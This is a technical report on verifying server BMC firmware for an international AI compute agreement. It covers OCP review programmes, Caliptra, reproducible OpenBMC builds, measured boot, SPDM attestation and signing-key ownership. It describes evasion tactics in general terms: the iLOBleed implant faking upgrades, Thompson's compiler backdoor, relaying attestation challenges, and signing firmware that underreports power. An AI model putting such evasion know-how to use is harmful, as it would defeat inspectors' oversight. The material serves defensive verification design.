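| Older versions | A device must refuse to go back to an earlier firmware version | An operator cannot return to a version that auditors have approved |
| Processor updates | The customer must be able to get processor microcode (the processor's internal firmware) without involving the server maker | One company fewer controls the update channel, but the processor's maker still does |
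| Recovery | Someone must be able to restore corrupted firmware without visiting the server | A faulty update is less likely to disable a data centre for long |
| Root of trust | A server must have a dedicated one, preferably Caliptra | Checking no longer depends on the BMC alone |

The rule against older versions improves security but would complicate a joint audit. Attackers sometimes install old firmware to exploit a known flaw, and the rule prevents this. But if two states spend six months approving a firmware image and the vendor then issues an urgent fix, the operator must either install the fix, which nobody has audited, or keep running firmware with a known flaw. If the operator installs the fix and the auditors later find a problem with it, the device won't accept the version they approved.

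S.O.L.I.D. slightly loosens vendors' control over updates but does little about their other means of control. It requires an outside laboratory to review the design and source code, and the vendor to publish a short report, but it doesn't require the vendor to publish the source code. OCP's 2021 overview described three security badges that would have encouraged vendors to share their code: bronze for basic features, silver for making the source available to customers, and gold for publishing it.

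The requirements are too recent to say how many servers meet them. The root-of-trust chip on AIC's card is optional, so a card can follow DC-SCM without the dedicated root of trust that S.O.L.I.D. requires. Vendors also have some latitude, because the laboratory can explain why a device that fails a requirement is secure anyway, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. The article ends by promoting the review service of Keysight, a testing company.

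### S.A.F.E.: a laboratory reads the source code

Before 2023, large cloud companies each hired their own experts to examine suppliers' firmware. A supplier with ten customers might face ten reviews, and might refuse to show its code to a customer that was also a competitor. In response, the Open Compute Project introduced a shared review, described in its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023, last revised in October 2024). An approved laboratory reads the source code once, and all the customers can use the result.

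To have new BMC firmware reviewed, a server maker first chooses a laboratory from OCP's approved list, and the two agree on what the review will cover. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the next steps from the perspective of one such laboratory, NCC Group. The server maker hands over internal design documents, circuit diagrams and the source code, and makes its engineers available for questions. The laboratory starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how, and writes one itself if the server maker has none.

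The review can have up to three stages, each building on the last. In the first, experts read the code, including the boot ROM, mostly by hand. They look for built-in passwords, leftover debugging features, memory-handling errors and ways around secure boot. They also list sensitive functions, such as remote updates and commands that need no login. The second stage covers the boundaries between components. In one device, NCC Group's reviewers found an unclear boundary that would have let the main system and a newly developed protected area attack each other. The third stage covers physical attacks. In one recent review, the laboratory disturbed a device's main chip to try to make it skip its firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

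The laboratory gives the server maker a detailed report. The server maker fixes what it can, and the laboratory tests the fixes. If the server maker then asks for a short-form report, the laboratory writes and signs one, and either party can submit it to OCP's public code repository. The laboratory can refuse this request if it did not receive enough information to do the work. The review has no pass or fail result. When the server maker releases another version of the firmware, the laboratory reviews the differences and the process starts again.

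Outsiders see only part of the result:

| Material | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document | What the laboratory agreed to examine | Anyone, after publication |
| Short-form report | The vendor, the device, the firmware's hash, and a severity score and brief summary for each vulnerability | Anyone, after publication |
| Detailed report | The methods, the days of work, the areas not fully tested, and a full account of each finding | The vendor, and usually others only under a confidentiality agreement |
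| Source code and circuit diagrams | The firmware and hardware themselves | The vendor and the laboratory |

The vendor decides whether the public sees a report. *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, by IOActive, another approved laboratory, tells vendors that they can delay the report until they have fixed the flaws, or not publish it. OCP's framework also lets a vendor leave serious unfixed vulnerabilities out of a published report for a limited time, typically up to 90 days. A short-form report with no findings could therefore mean that the laboratory found nothing, that the vendor fixed everything, or that a finding is still under embargo. Vendors can share embargoed findings privately with their cloud customers, according to IOActive, so those customers may know of a flaw that a foreign government reading the public report does not.

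S.A.F.E. gives a handful of people at the laboratory access to the vendor's source code. Everyone else has to rely on their judgment, but can tell which firmware image the laboratory reviewed because the report contains its hash.

### Would a S.A.F.E. report satisfy a foreign government?

Suppose a monitored state that is worried about sabotage buys AI servers from a company in the inspecting state, and the company provides a S.A.F.E. report on the BMC firmware but not the source code. If the hash in the report matched the firmware image they received, the monitored state's engineers would know that the company sent them the same image it submitted for review, not one made specially for them.

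They could not tell from the hash whether to believe the laboratory. The vendor chooses the laboratory, and OCP's advisory committee decides which laboratories to approve. Open Compute Project lists three people from Google and Microsoft as the programme's team. A laboratory must not be controlled by a company it reviews or affiliated with a firm that sells software vulnerabilities, and new laboratories serve a year's probation. The framework has no equivalent rule about links to an intelligence agency, although OCP can suspend a laboratory whose "allegiances" it questions. These safeguards may satisfy a cloud company in California but probably not a rival government.

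The government would also want to know whether the image was built from the code that the laboratory read. The framework calls for an inspection of the source and a hash of the firmware, but its list of review tasks doesn't include rebuilding the image to confirm that it matches the source. Unless the laboratory does this extra work, the vendor keeps control of the build.

A review offers some protection against deliberate backdoors, because much of what reviewers look for, such as built-in passwords and hidden commands, could be either an accident or a backdoor. But S.A.F.E. assumes that the vendor wants the laboratory to find problems. OCP's threat model includes a manufacturer signing a backdoor, which OCP attributes to an insecure development environment where someone has tampered with the code before it is signed. A rival government would also worry about a manufacturer that knowingly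 signed a backdoor.

A S.A.F.E. report on secret code would therefore not be enough on its own for a government that distrusts the vendor's country. Nor would it be enough for the other state if the monitored state's own industry built the servers and a laboratory there reviewed them. It would be better for each state to appoint a laboratory, and for both laboratories to examine the same source code and rebuild the image. The framework lets customers ask for a review, but the vendor selects the reviewer, so the states would need the vendor's agreement or a law compelling it.

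If the code were open source, a government could check the laboratory's findings for itself. This was possible for one S.A.F.E. review, in which NCC Group examined Caliptra's public code and found 26 vulnerabilities. Caliptra's developers addressed them before NCC Group published its full report. Anyone could read the code to check a finding or look for vulnerabilities the reviewers had missed.

### Caliptra: a root of trust with a public design

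Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers build into larger chips, such as processors, GPUs and storage controllers. It gives a chip an identity, records which firmware the chip started with, and signs that record for anyone who asks. The project began at OCP, which still publishes the main versions of its specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, keeps the working code, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*.

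Its developers publish more than most makers of security chips do, including the specification, boot ROM, firmware and RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes the chip's logic before engineers turn it into a physical layout. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the current RTL, version 2.1, in October 2025. It includes signature and encryption methods intended to withstand quantum computers, and a way to reload firmware from outside the chip during recovery. It also lets a device's owner endorse the code that runs on it, which could eventually matter for the signing key.

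Caliptra reduces vendors' control through the chip because outsiders can read the boot ROM and the logic that everything else depends on. They still have to trust the chipmaker to manufacture that design unchanged, and the rest of the chip around Caliptra may be entirely closed.

A Google engineer told Dark Reading that by 2024 Google was putting Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in their processors, GPUs, storage drives and BMCs. The BMC chipmakers ASPEED, Nuvoton and Axiado have joined the project's community, according to Antmicro's *Caliptra*. A member's current chips may not contain Caliptra, so an auditor would have to check each model.

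Anyone can contribute to Caliptra or use it, including engineers from a rival state. But the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, make up its technical committee, which decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). All four are American. Because the licence is open, a state that disagreed with them could make its own version of the design, but the other side would then have to audit every change.

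## Can anyone check that a server runs the published source code?

To check that a server runs OpenBMC's published source code, an auditor has to establish that the firmware image was built from that code and that the server's BMC is running that image. Reading the code shows what it would do, not whether a particular server runs it. Britain's inspectors had this problem with Huawei, whose source code they could read but could not match to its products.

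Few projects let customers check both what program a server is running and which source code it came from, even where the project's security depends on it. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor for running sensitive programs. Customers are supposed to trust such a program because the processor can send them a signed hash of it. Only 27 of the deployments offered both source code and a reference to compare it with. The researchers compiled 25 of these and got the right hash for ten, in three cases only after the developers gave them unpublished information. In the other 105 deployments, a customer could confirm that a hash was genuine but not which source code had produced it.

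### Rebuilding a firmware image

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy of the result. The environment includes the compiler's version and settings. Two people who have each built an image can then compare hashes to check that the images match.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons:

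| What varies | How it gets into the image | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Programs and archives record when someone built them | Give the build tools a fixed date |
| Folder names | The compiler copies the full path of a source file into the program | Replace the paths with standard ones |
| Order of files | Two computers list the same files in a different order | Sort the files first |
| User and computer names | The Linux kernel records who compiled it and where | Set both names to fixed values |
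| Compression | A tool that works on several pieces at once may pack them in a different order | Use a version that keeps the order fixed |
| Chance | A compiler generates random identifiers, or leftover memory contents affect its output | Fix the random values and clear the memory |

Wilde and colleagues list most of these causes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* covers the names, and Reproducible Builds' *System images* covers compression. These causes can change the firmware's hash without changing what the firmware does. A backdoor would also change the hash, so a mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the firmware.

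Anyone repeating a build also has to know which source and build environment to use. According to *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), outsiders can verify a published file only if they can work out both from the file itself. OpenBMC images contain some of this information in a small identification file. Part of that file's recipe, *os-release.bbappend*, adds the board's name and a version number from the version-control system, with a mark if the source folder contained unrecorded changes. But a dishonest builder could falsify these labels, and they do not describe a private layer kept elsewhere.

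### How reproducible are Yocto and OpenBMC?

OpenBMC's developers build their images with Yocto. According to the Yocto Project's *Reproducible Builds*, the same configuration must produce the same output no matter when or in which folder someone builds it, or which version of Linux their computer runs. Yocto therefore replaces file paths with standard ones, gives each recipe access only to the software it depends on, and restricts which of the computer's own tools a build can use. Its automated test builds a large collection of software twice and compares the results.

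Yocto comes very close to meeting this standard. A test log dated 5 June (Yocto Project, 2026) covers 12,744 packages in three packaging formats. All the packages matched in one format, and two packages from gettext, a set of translation tools, differed in each of the others. This run tested changes that Yocto's developers had not yet merged into the main code. A run in December 2025 had one mismatch among 12,632 packages (Yocto Project, 2025). Both runs officially failed because the test allows no unexplained difference.

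These results don't extend to a complete OpenBMC image. The test compares individual packages, and packing them into a file system afterwards can introduce more differences. In *The state of reproducible Builds*, Watt (2019) described an early version of the test that also compared packages, and wanted to expand it. Yocto's guarantee also covers only its build tool and core layer. It no longer applies when any other layer is added, and OpenBMC adds many.

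OpenBMC also deliberately puts a timestamp in its images. BMCs running OpenBMC would not accept an update with the same version identifier as the installed firmware, which inconvenienced developers who had only rebuilt an image. Kobylak (2021), in *Changing the os-release BUILD_ID back to its default value of DATETIME*, proposed including the build time in the identifier. William Kennington of Google replied that he would prefer deterministic builds, but Patrick Williams did not think a completely reproducible build was possible at the time anyway. The project adopted the timestamp that November. In 2019, a contributor to a Yocto mailing list had warned that adding a build date "wrecks reproducible builds" (*Openembedded-core Digest, Vol 106, Issue 126*).

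In December 2025, OpenBMC's recipe still included the timestamp field, `BUILD_ID`, without giving it a fixed value. By default, Yocto Project sets the field to the date and time of the build, but anyone can set a fixed value instead.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that two parties can build identical copies of a complete OpenBMC image. Doing so is probably achievable, since similar work on other firmware is well advanced. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* describes a service that builds coreboot (open-source boot firmware for the host) twice under varying conditions and compares the files. However, the service uses the same compiler both times and leaves out the programs that coreboot would start.

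### Two states build the same commit

Suppose engineers in an inspecting state and a monitored state each download OpenBMC commit `5577bf45a231`, the one that introduced the timestamp. They build it for `p10bmc`, an IBM board, and have already dealt with every other source of variation. Each team runs these commands and then calculates the SHA-256 hash of the image:

```
. setup p10bmc
bitbake obmc-phosphor-image
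```

They try this twice. The first time, both teams put the same `BUILD_ID` in the board's settings. The second time, they leave the default, and the monitored state starts its build 45 minutes later. The hashes below are invented and show only the first 12 of 64 characters:

| Attempt | Inspecting state | Monitored state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed `BUILD_ID` | `20211231120000`, hash `7c41e09b52d8` | `20211231120000`, hash `7c41e09b52d8` | Match |
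| Default `BUILD_ID` | `20211025151654`, hash `e2935fa10c67` | `20211025160154`, hash `08bd6c74f3a9` | No match |

The second attempt uses the same source code, and the firmware behaves the same way apart from the version information it displays. Yet the hashes are completely different, and comparing them doesn't reveal how much the firmware differs. A hidden account with a secret password would have produced the same kind of mismatch.

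The engineers can find the cause by unpacking and comparing both images with a program such as diffoscope. They can also repeat the build with the other side's timestamp. Kobylak pointed out that someone recreating an old image can copy the build time from its file name. If the inspecting state rebuilds with that timestamp and the hashes match, the timestamp was the only difference. Otherwise, the two states have another difference to investigate.

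### Signatures inside the image

An outsider does not have the signing key, so even a careful build will not match the signed official file. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* gives an example from a laptop's host firmware. The official file's hash begins `00b63383`, while the hash of a file built from the same source begins `c8beae48`. Dasharo's comparison tool, romscope, showed that the code was identical and only the parts related to signing differed.

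Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three ways to deal with this. The rebuilder can copy the official signature into the new image, compare the images with a tool that skips signatures, or strip the signature from the official image. The last two require an extra program, which auditors must also examine, because a program that ignored too many bytes could hide a backdoor. Copying the signature seems best for two states that distrust each other, since they could then compare complete files with any SHA-256 program.

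Most of these technical problems have known solutions, so the larger obstacle may be organisational. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers of programs for Intel's SGX, and 10 said that reproducibility was not a priority or that they had not considered it. Some projects combined work from several organisations, and no single developer controlled the whole build. BMC firmware, which is often the work of several companies, has the same problem.

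### A compromised compiler

Even a match between two honest teams can be misleading if they use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the danger in a 1984 lecture. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use an existing copy to build the next one. Thompson's attacker alters a compiler so that it does two extra things:

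1. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. When it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these alterations to the new copy.

The attacker then removes the extra lines from the compiler's source code. People who read the source will find nothing wrong, and people who rebuild the compiler with a compromised copy will reproduce the attack. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that independent builders who all use such a compiler can produce malicious programs with identical hashes. Both states in the example could have the same backdoor in their matching images.

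David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. He called it diverse double-compiling, because it requires a second compiler from a different origin. Below, A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B1, should behave like A, but its bytes will differ because T translates the source in its own way.
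2. Compile S again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden code and was compiled from S, then A and B1 are two translations of the same program. They should produce the same output from the same input, so B2 should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, B2 will lack the hidden code and differ from A.

The test requires that S be the complete source code of A and that T be able to compile it. T can have bugs or even backdoors, as long as none of them affects how it compiles S or what the result does. The compilers must give the same output every time, so the test also needs reproducible builds. The auditor must trust the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files. Even then, a match shows only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S for backdoors.

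Rival states could each choose their own compiler T instead of agreeing on one. Wheeler tested his method on GCC, the compiler that Yocto normally uses, and Yocto builds its own copy of GCC before it compiles the firmware. If the two states started with compilers of unrelated origin and produced the same image, a hidden attack in either starting compiler would be very unlikely. Another approach, bootstrappable builds, reduces or eliminates the precompiled programs that a build starts from, which leaves fewer places where someone could hide such an attack.

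### iLOBleed and the false version number

An auditor who has the hash of a trustworthy image still needs to know whether a server is running it. Administrators normally check the firmware version the BMC displays. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, an implant that had made this check useless. It was hidden in the firmware of HP's iLO controllers, and attackers had used it to wipe servers at Iranian organisations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*.

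When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the upgrade but reported that it had succeeded. It also wrote matching log entries and showed the new version number in the right places, according to Amnpardaz's account in SecurityWeek. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could infect the BMC from inside the server, even if the BMC's network cable was unplugged.

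The attackers made one visible mistake. Hulshof notes in *DIVD-2021-00039* that they had not copied the appearance of the latest web interface, so the new version number appeared on an old-looking page. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* recommends looking for this discrepancy, though a more careful attacker would have avoided it by copying the new page too.

Up-to-date firmware was not a complete defence either. *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) preserves a reply in which someone from Amnpardaz wrote that the company had seen related attacks on fully patched servers, but had found the persistent implant only on the fourth version of iLO.

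Firmware that can report a false version number can also report a false hash of itself. An inspector therefore needs evidence from hardware that the firmware cannot alter, or from equipment outside the server.

### Measured boot

Measured boot creates a record of the firmware as a device starts. Secure boot stops unapproved software from running, whereas measured boot lets it run and records its hash. For a BMC with a suitable root of trust, the steps would be roughly these:

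1. A protected register in the root of trust starts at a known value, such as zero.
2. The boot ROM calculates the hash of the boot loader, adds it to the register and starts the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same with the Linux kernel.
4. The boot loader or kernel does the same with the file system that contains the BMC's services.

"Adding" here means a particular calculation:

`new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the new hash)`

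Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value depends on every hash and the order in which they were added. If an attacker altered the boot loader to record a false hash for the kernel, the boot ROM would have recorded the altered boot loader's hash before starting it, and the attacker could not remove that hash.

As with secure boot, the verifier has to trust the boot ROM. It also has to trust that the register resets only when the BMC does. If the root of trust is a separate chip, someone with access to the board might restart that chip alone and send it the hashes of approved firmware. Building the root of trust into the BMC chip, as Caliptra's design allows, makes this harder.

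An auditor can't assume that every OpenBMC board has such protections. OpenBMC's README still lists "Verified Boot" as a feature in progress, so the auditor would have to check what each board and chip maker provides.

### An attestation exchange, step by step

A device can send its measurements to a verifier through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a set of messages standardised by DMTF, the association that also maintains Redfish. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025. Its contributors include engineers from Alibaba and Lenovo as well as Google, Intel and NVIDIA, and it supports SM2, a Chinese signature standard. ISO/IEC published SPDM as an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. Two rival states might therefore find the protocol easier to accept than one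 company's private method.

The command names below come from NVIDIA (2025), which lists what its devices support under the older version 1.1:

| Step | What happens | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on terms | `GET_VERSION`, `GET_CAPABILITIES` and `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS` settle the version, features and signature method | The chosen methods are secure |
| Identify the device | `GET_DIGESTS` and `GET_CERTIFICATE` fetch its certificates | The manufacturer certified only genuine devices |
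| Test the identity | `CHALLENGE` sends a random number, which the device includes in a signed answer | The device's secret key has never left its chip |
| Collect the evidence | `GET_MEASUREMENTS` asks for signed measurements, with another random number | The root of trust recorded the firmware correctly |
| Judge the evidence | The verifier compares the measurements with approved values | The approved values came from a reliable source |

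The random numbers prevent the device from replaying an old answer. The measurements can cover more than one piece of firmware. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists several for a network card, including a version number, a hash of changeable firmware and a hash of the server maker's settings.

Reproducible builds matter most in the last step, because an inspecting state that can rebuild an image can calculate the approved hash itself instead of having to accept the vendor's value.

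A valid answer also leaves two ways to cheat. Boot measurements describe the firmware at startup, so they don't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw and alters a program in memory. A monitored state could also forward the verifier's messages to an approved server in another room, which would answer them correctly. To prevent this, inspectors would need to link each device's public key to a particular machine, for example by recording the key when they installed a sealed card.

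### Reading the flash chip from outside

Inspectors can also disconnect the server from power, attach a reader to the BMC's flash chip and copy its contents. An implant like iLOBleed could not interfere by faking a version number, because none of the BMC's software would be running. The inspectors could then compare the copy with an image they had built.

A hash of the whole chip is of little use for this comparison, because the chip also holds logs, network settings and keys, which differ between servers. In OpenBMC's traditional flash layout, the firmware stores changes in a writable area that it lays over the read-only system, so a file in the writable area can take the place of an original file with the same name. Inspectors who checked only the read-only part could miss a substituted program, and measured boot would miss it too if the measurements left out the writable area. Inspectors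 would have to examine the writable files separately or insist that the operator erase them.

Inspectors who read the flash chip with an external reader don't have to trust the BMC's software or the manufacturer's certificates, but they do have to trust the reader and the flash chip. A specially made chip could give the BMC one set of contents and the reader another. The board might also have a second flash chip, and a flash reader can't reach the boot ROM, which is inside the BMC chip. Inspectors couldn't read encrypted firmware without the key.

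A verifier can request attestation from thousands of running servers over a network. Reading a server's flash chip requires a visit and a shutdown, so inspectors could realistically do it only for a sample. It would make sense to use both methods, because inspectors reading the chip could find altered firmware that had somehow produced a correct attestation, unless the monitored state had also tampered with the hardware.

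### Bolted, an experiment from 2019

Researchers had combined reproducible firmware and attestation in a working cloud by 2019. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) described Bolted, a system for customers who rent whole physical servers but do not want to rely on the cloud provider's claims about them. The customer is in a similar position to an inspecting state, though the setting is much friendlier.

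Bolted gave the provider as little to do as possible. The provider ran a small program, about 3,000 lines long, that assigned servers and separated their networks. Customers could run everything else themselves:

1. The customer reserved a server, and the provider's program moved it to an isolated network called an airlock.
2. The server started LinuxBoot, open-source host firmware with a reproducible build. Where the researchers could not install it in the server's flash chip, the server downloaded it during startup.
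3. The server's Trusted Platform Module signed the startup measurements, and the customer's own verifier compared them with a list of approved hashes.
4. A server that passed joined the customer's network and received the keys to its encrypted disk and network connections. A server that failed went into a pool of rejected machines.

Attestation added about 25% to the time needed to prepare a server. With LinuxBoot in its flash chip, an attested server was ready in under four minutes. LinuxBoot completed the initial hardware checks in about 40 seconds, compared with about four minutes for the standard firmware. The system could also keep checking a server after startup. When the researchers ran an unapproved script on one server, the others cut it off from their encrypted network in about three seconds.

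Encryption, which customers needed if they did not trust the provider's network and storage, added far more overhead. It slowed a large sorting job by about 30% and made one communication-heavy scientific program take about three times as long. These figures come from a 10-gigabit network, so they are a poor guide to how much encryption would slow down workloads in a modern AI data centre.

The trial was also small, with multi-server tests on only 16 machines. These lacked hardware Trusted Platform Modules, so the researchers emulated the chips and the delay they would cause. Preparation slowed noticeably as the number of servers rose from eight to 16, partly because the prototype could attest only one server at a time.

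Bolted measured the firmware that the host's main processors run but did not check the BMC. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues listed BMCs, some GPUs and some network cards among the components whose firmware remained a threat. They assumed that the provider could not use the BMC to rewrite the host's firmware remotely. They also trusted the provider to keep the hardware physically secure and, where a server's original firmware had to stay, to supply its approved hashes. Under an AI agreement, the monitored state would be in the provider's position.

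## Who decides which firmware a server accepts?

When a BMC uses secure boot, whoever holds the signing key decides what it can run. Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne (2018), in *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices*, call this party the firmware owner and point out that it may not have bought the device or even physically possess it. On most servers the firmware owner is the vendor. Buyers who want to run their own build of OpenBMC have to take over that role, which is possible only if the vendor permits it and the chip supports it.

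### From the first key to the file system

The AST2600, the ASPEED chip that preceded the AST2700, can check the first piece of BMC firmware in hardware. IBM engineers designed a way to continue the checks from there, described by Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, and later added it to upstream while working on IBM's Power10 servers. The sequence is:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a public key into the chip's one-time programmable memory and turns on secure boot. *Secure Boot & Image Signing*, an online tutorial, burns in the key's SHA-256 hash instead, which does the same job.
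2. When the BMC starts, the boot ROM copies a small first boot loader into the chip's internal memory and checks its signature against that key.
3. The first boot loader contains a second public key, which it uses to check U-Boot, the main boot loader.
4. U-Boot checks the Linux kernel, a description of the board's hardware and the small set of files that Linux needs to start.
5. Linux starts and opens the main file system, which contains OpenBMC's services.

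If a check fails, the BMC tries a backup image.

IBM's design stops at step 4, so it doesn't cover the main file system. Unless the board's maker adds another check, an intruder could leave the signed kernel alone and replace bmcweb, the program that answers administrators' requests. An auditor therefore has to find out where the chain ends on each board.

A board's maker also has to turn signing on. In OpenBMC's *socsec-sign.bbclass*, the build instructions for signing the first boot loader, signing is off by default and the builder supplies the key. For the kernel, Kiwi, an IBM engineer, added a development key to the public code and labelled it insecure. Anyone could use that key to sign a kernel for a server that still trusted it, so Engel requires production keys on every system that leaves the factory.

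### Open code on a locked board

Dell sells servers that come with OpenBMC but won't run a buyer's own build of it. It offers selected cloud companies Open Server Manager, its version of OpenBMC for certain PowerEdge servers. According to Dell's *Enabling Open Embedded Systems Management on PowerEdge Servers*, the company stayed as close to upstream OpenBMC as possible, but the hardware root of trust accepts only Dell's version. Dell also by default disables the root shell, which gives full access to the BMC's Linux system.

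Dell's customers can manage several brands of server with the same software, and they can read the upstream code. But if they find a bug, they can't install their own fix and must wait for Dell to sign one, as they would with closed firmware. Of the five levers, Dell has given up some control over the source code and kept the other four.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) began from a similar position. According to OpenBMC's notes on HPE hardware, the company designed the BMC chip in its Gen10 servers to run only firmware that HPE had released. In *Hello to OpenBMC Team*, Garrett (2020) told other developers that his team at HPE was using servers modified to get around this protection for its OpenBMC work.

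### How a buyer takes over

HPE lists the ProLiant DL360 Gen11 as able to run OpenBMC through a "Transfer of Ownership" process in iLO 6, its closed BMC firmware. The process uses a pair of keys. According to 9elements' *Canopy BMC*, an OpenBMC distribution for these servers that first appeared in 2026, the buyer must sign each image with the private key. After the transfer, the buyer can build, sign and install OpenBMC without sending each version to HPE.

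The buyer also takes on work that HPE would otherwise do. On its OpenBMC page, HPE advises customers to have dedicated engineers, a security officer and the ability to manage digital signatures. Customers can switch back to iLO, so the chip presumably still accepts HPE's firmware in some form. HPE has published little about how the switch back works or whether HPE itself can start it. An inspector would want to know because the same process could replace audited firmware.

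The transfer doesn't make everything open either. On the Gen10 test machines, a block of compiled code from HPE ran before any of the open firmware. The Gen11 images also come with several versions of this boot block, and 9elements notes that it still needs to be clarified exactly which version goes with which server model.

Dell has patented a more limited arrangement, though the patent doesn't show that Dell sells it. In *Method to securely allow a customer to install and boot their own firmware* (Cho, Brown and Savage, 2021), the customer writes a boot block containing their own public keys. The BMC computes a hash of the block using a secret unique to that BMC, and the customer sends the block and hash to Dell. If Dell approves, it signs them, and the block will then start only on that machine. The customer can sign later firmware without asking Dell again. But Dell would have a list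 of every BMC running customer firmware, and could refuse to approve more.

On an AST2600, whether a new owner can take control of the firmware depends on how the manufacturer filled the one-time memory. In a discussion quoted in Reynolds's *Secure boot/signed images and GPL code* (2020), the developer Vernon Mauery explained that if a key slot is still empty, a new owner can burn in a key, retire all the old ones and take control. If the manufacturer has filled every slot, control can never be transferred this way. Engel's partial solution keeps the second key on a separate memory chip, where someone at the machine can replace it after moving a jumper (a small connector on the board). The new owner then controls U-Boot and the kernel, but never the first boot loader.

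The largest cloud companies can avoid a transfer by ordering boards with their own keys installed. Facebook added verified boot to its own OpenBMC code before IBM wrote its design. Google has Titan, a separate security chip that IBM considered and rejected because it required extra hardware. Little is public about which keys these companies' current servers accept, or whether a manufacturing partner also holds one.

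Two broader schemes may eventually replace these one-off methods. Device Ownership Transfer, an OCP specification by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, adds the owner's signature to the vendor's. The owner installs one key to approve firmware and a second to lock the first in place. OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip, has a draft procedure that lets owners transfer a chip "without assistance (or interference)" from its manufacturer. The current owner can name the next owner, who tests their firmware before the transfer becomes final.

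| Process | What someone can undo | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dell Open Server Manager | The customer can convert to Dell's closed firmware, though some versions don't allow it | Dell's signature requirement |
| HPE Transfer of Ownership | The buyer can return to iLO | HPE's boot block |
| AST2600 with an empty slot | A new owner can retire old keys | Retired keys, permanently, and every key once the slots are full |
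| IBM's second key | Someone at the machine can replace it | The key for the first boot loader |
| OCP ownership transfer | The owner can unlock the device, and the vendor can remove the owner's keys during a repair | The vendor's own signature check, if there is one |
| OpenTitan draft | The owner can change its keys or pass the chip on | A chip left without an owner, until an outside party with special authority repairs it |

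The Dell and HPE options are for general-purpose servers, not the large GPU systems that an AI agreement would mainly cover.

### Control passes to the operator

For an ordinary company, a successful transfer solves the problem because the vendor can no longer veto the company's firmware, and an attacker who steals the vendor's key may not be able to use it. In an agreement between rival states, however, the transfer gives this control to the operator, which belongs to the monitored state.

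Suppose a data centre in the monitored state uses servers from a company in the inspecting state. If the servers accept only firmware signed with the vendor's key, the operator cannot install firmware that reports 60% of the real power consumption, because the vendor would never sign it. The agreement's negotiators may not have planned this protection. After control over signing is transferred to the operator, its engineers could make the alteration in an afternoon by changing the service that publishes power readings, rebuilding OpenBMC and signing the result. Secure boot would accept this image just as it would an unaltered one.

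OpenBMC thus makes the firmware easier for the inspecting state to read, but also easier for the monitored state to change. The signature would no longer help inspectors detect an altered image, but attestation could still expose it if the root of trust is sound and the inspectors know the correct hash.

Leaving the signing key with a foreign vendor isn't fair to the monitored state, which would remain exposed to a hostile signed update. If the vendor is from the monitored state's own industry, the inspecting state would lose little from a transfer, because the vendor's control of the key never protected it.

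Engel's jumper is a good defence against a remote intruder, who can't reach the board, but the operator's staff can move it whenever they like. The design can also let U-Boot skip its checks when the jumper is set. IBM's answer was to record the jumper's position and the second key in the Trusted Platform Module, so that a verifier can see both. An inspecting state should require either that record or a board with no such jumper.

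Software can allow similar exceptions. Notes from an OpenBMC security meeting describe a signed token that a manufacturer could issue for a single server (OpenBMC, 2023). An administrator would upload the token, and the BMC would carry out the action it permits, such as resetting a password or starting an insecure image once for debugging. If a server had this feature, the states would have to control the key that signs tokens as carefully as the key that signs firmware.

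### Four ways to hold the key

Two states could instead require more than one signature. Palmer and colleagues give a similar example, in which one fictional state hands a device to another and neither trusts the other. The device stores its current owner, its previous owner, a named successor and whether the previous owner can take it back. While a transfer is reversible, either side can control the device alone. An AI agreement would need a device that requires both sides to act together. Palmer and colleagues say their system could easily be extended to do this by storing how many signatures a command needs.

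The operator can always leave a fix uninstalled, so the last column of this table covers an operator who wants the fix.

| Arrangement | Who can install firmware secretly | Who can block an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor signs | The vendor, by sending the operator an altered update | The vendor |
| The operator signs | The operator, and therefore the monitored state | Nobody |
| Both states must sign | Neither state alone | Either state |
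| Two of three must sign: the two states and a neutral body | Any two signers who hide it from the third | The inspecting state and the neutral body together |

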